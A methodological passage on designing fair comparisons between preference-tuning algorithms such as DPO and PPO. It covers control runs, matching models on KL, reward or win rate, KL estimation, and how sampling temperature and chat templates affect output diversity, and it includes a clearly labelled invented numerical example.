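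Testing three algorithms at three KL strengths with five seeds each takes 45 runs, not counting controls. The compute needed depends heavily on the models and the length of training. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, while Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours to compare DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO.

### Three controls

**Further SFT on the preferred responses** tests whether more training on the same text would have caused the change. If diversity falls after DPO but not after this SFT, exposure to the preferred text can't explain the fall. The control is necessary because SFT alone can have a large effect. *TMS* (2026) reports that SFT on one worked solution per problem improved first-attempt accuracy on MATH but sharply reduced the entropy of the model's final answers, while GRPO preserved much more of it. Part of the entropy drop after SFT may reflect higher accuracy.

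This control removes the contrast with rejected responses, but the raters' preferences still affect the training data because they chose the responses. Another SFT run, on a response picked at random from each pair, would remove that influence too. The control is less informative about PPO, which never trains the model on the stored responses.

**Shuffled labels** test whether the algorithm would have caused the change whatever the raters preferred. For each pair, a coin flip decides which response counts as preferred. The prompts, responses, loss and settings stay the same. If each order is equally likely, the average DPO loss for a margin m is

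½ × [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when m is 0, and rises to 0.81 when m is 1. A model that learned only the general pattern in the labels would therefore stay at the reference model. A real model will still drift, because it sees each pair with one label and can memorise that label. If diversity then falls as much as it does with the real labels at the same KL, the raters' preferences aren't needed to explain the drop. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data can't be used to test this, because they changed the order of the examples and kept the labels.

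For PPO, a reward model trained on the shuffled labels should give all responses similar scores. Some algorithms amplify the small differences that remain. GRPO, for example, divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 0.49 and 0.51 become −1 and 1. Random differences can then affect training as strongly as real preferences, so the spread of the original scores matters too.

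Training on **length-balanced pairs** tests whether a preference for longer or shorter responses caused the change. Suppose the preferred response is longer in 7,000 of 10,000 pairs and shorter in 3,000. Researchers could keep 3,000 of each, with length differences of similar size in both groups. They should compare the result with a run on 6,000 randomly chosen pairs, because a smaller dataset could itself change the model. If responses still become longer after training on the balanced pairs, the length imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

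Researchers must also train PPO's reward model on the balanced pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes how a reward model trained on examples where longer answers are better might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. For studies of refusal, researchers should balance harmful and harmless prompts separately. Refusals are often short, so balancing all the pairs together could change how often the preferred answer is a refusal.

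### A hypothetical example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an SFT checkpoint has a semantic diversity of 0.40, and researchers compare later models at a realised KL of 5 nats (low) and 20 nats (high).

| Training after the SFT checkpoint | Diversity at low KL | Diversity at high KL |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| PPO | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 0.37 | 0.31 |

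Comparing only the high-KL DPO model with the low-KL PPO model would make DPO appear to reduce diversity by 0.11. At matched KL, DPO's diversity is 0.01 lower than PPO's when KL is low and 0.04 higher when KL is high. Averaging these differences puts DPO 0.015 higher, which describes neither case well.

At high KL, further SFT, the control, reduces diversity by 0.09, compared with 0.14 for DPO and 0.18 for PPO. About two-thirds of DPO's loss and half of PPO's therefore also occur when a model drifts equally far without comparing preferred and rejected responses. The remaining losses, 0.05 for DPO and 0.09 for PPO, could come from optimising the preferences, which training on shuffled labels would help to test. At low KL, the remaining losses are only 0.01 for DPO and zero for PPO, so any effect of the preference signal depends strongly on the setup.

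The differences between algorithms need to be compared with the variation between seeds. If diversity varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference of 0.01 would be too small to distinguish from chance with a few runs. The difference of 0.04 would not quite be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with three runs per algorithm, but it would be with five.

### What to match on

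One objection to matching on KL is that the algorithm partly determines how far a model drifts. If models trained with DPO usually drift further than those trained with PPO and lose diversity as a result, a comparison at equal KL leaves out that effect of choosing DPO.

Suppose that, with their usual settings, DPO ends at the high KL in the example and PPO at the low KL. A developer who switches from PPO to DPO then does lose 0.11, but that figure is wrong as an estimate of DPO's effect at a given KL.

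The 0.11 also doesn't divide neatly between algorithm and drift, because the split depends on which changes first. Switching from PPO to DPO at low KL loses 0.01, and then raising DPO's KL loses another 0.10. In the opposite order, raising PPO's KL loses 0.15, and then switching to DPO at high KL recovers 0.04.

Equal KL doesn't guarantee equal optimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. PPO needed far more KL for similar changes in quality, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same difference. A model can drift in ways that don't affect its reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore advises against using KL to compare how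 much different methods have optimised a model.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless compared online and offline training at equal KL. Their comparison is easier to justify than one between PPO and best-of-n, because both kinds of training used the same loss and changed the model's parameters. But the objection still applies to comparing DPO with PPO, so it is worth matching models in other ways too.

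| Matched on | Question |
|---|---|
| Realised KL | Do the algorithms change the output differently at the same drift? |
| Reward | Which algorithm has smaller side effects for the same reward? |
| Win rate | Which algorithm has smaller side effects when a judge rates the models equally good? |
| Usual recipe | What changes when a developer switches from one algorithm to the other in practice? |

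The comparison should score responses with a separate reward model that neither DPO nor PPO used in training. PPO can exploit errors in the reward model it trains on, so that model's scores may overstate how good PPO's responses are.

Win rate comes closer to what users care about but depends on the judge. In the January 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, the judge model agreed with human annotators 62% to 80% of the time on helpfulness questions, and the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. The judge may also favour long answers. A checkpoint from before the win rate peaks and one from after can have the same win rate but very different drift, so the comparison should use checkpoints from before the peak.

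Comparing methods that were each trained with their usual recipe includes every difference between the recipes. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), PPO's learning rate was six times DPO's, and GRPO had a length penalty but no KL penalty. If GRPO produced shorter responses than DPO with these settings, the length penalty could be the reason.

How carefully each method's settings are tuned also affects the comparison. Ahrabian and colleagues criticise the common practice of comparing a new method at its best settings with an old method at its defaults. In their tests, DPO fell further behind SimPO when both were tuned less carefully. It won 47.5% of comparisons when each method used its best settings, but only 44.3% when each used settings at the 75th percentile of its results.

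The same saved checkpoints can be used to compare the methods on KL, reward and win rate. If DPO reduces diversity less than PPO in all three comparisons, the conclusion is much stronger than if it does so in only one.

### Measuring KL

Researchers should estimate realised KL from responses written by the model they are evaluating. *AlphaDPO* (2024) compared two methods at four checkpoints with different KLs, and also plotted KL on the stored preferred and rejected responses. Measurements on stored text can miss drift toward responses that don't appear in the data, a known risk with DPO.

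Response length also complicates matching. A model that drifts by 0.1 nats per token has a KL of 10 nats for a 100-token response and 20 nats for a 200-token one. Matching two models on KL per response would require the model with longer responses to drift less per token. Reporting KL per token as well shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of measure. The KL estimates also need enough samples, especially when the difference between algorithms is small. Tang and colleagues used 256 prompts for each estimate.

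### Temperature, chat template and prompts

The sampling temperature can change how much models differ. Suppose one model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another gives them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, two samples differ 48% of the time for the first model and 32% for the second, a gap of 16 points. At a temperature of 0.6, the gap is 28 points, and at 0 it disappears because each model always gives its more probable answer. A study should therefore use the same temperature for every model and preferably report results at more than one.

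A limit on response length can also hide differences. Ahrabian and colleagues cut off responses at 256 tokens, so their length figures could understate how wordy a model had become.

The chat template, which marks the user's message and the start of the model's reply, can have as large an effect as preference tuning. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, once with the full template and once with only the instruction. Responses were more diverse without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For short story completions, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a semantic diversity of 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The effect doesn't require preference tuning, because the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which had none, scored 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it.

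Raising the temperature increased diversity less with the template than with the plain prompt, so a higher temperature doesn't correct for the difference in format. Even plain-text labels for the user and the assistant reduced diversity.

The template affects quality too. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a chat template. The model solved 39% of GSM8K problems when tested with the template and 24% without it, but did better on HumanEval without it. A model they trained and tested without a template solved 44% of GSM8K problems. For GSM8K, matching the training format therefore seems to matter more than using a template.

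DPO and PPO models trained from the same SFT checkpoint can use that checkpoint's prompt template. Comparisons with the base model are harder because it has not learned the template. Testing the base model and a tuned model with and without the template would show how much of the difference between their outputs comes from the prompt.

Researchers should test every model on the same prompts, chosen before they see any results. The prompts should include tasks that resemble the training data and tasks that don't, because the algorithms may differ on only one kind. For example, Li found a wide spread between methods on GSM8K, but a spread of less than half a point on three general reasoning tests.

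The comparison also depends on how answers are scored. Before any further training, Li's 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when its answers had to follow a set format and 62.9% when the scorer accepted other formats. Under the strict rule, a method that mainly improved the model's formatting could seem to have improved its mathematics.

### What a report must state

Before attributing a change to preference tuning or to one algorithm, a report must state:

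- the base model and SFT checkpoint, how their developers trained them, and the SFT checkpoint's results on every outcome;
- who or what wrote the responses and chose between them, and how long the preferred and rejected responses are;
- the learning rate, KL coefficient, number of training steps and amount of tuning for each algorithm;
- the realised KL, per response and per token, and which responses the estimate used;
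- the number of seeds and the variation between them;
- the results of the three controls, or which of them the study left out;
- whether the comparison matches models on KL, reward, win rate or usual recipe;
- the temperature, length limit, chat template, prompts and scoring rules.
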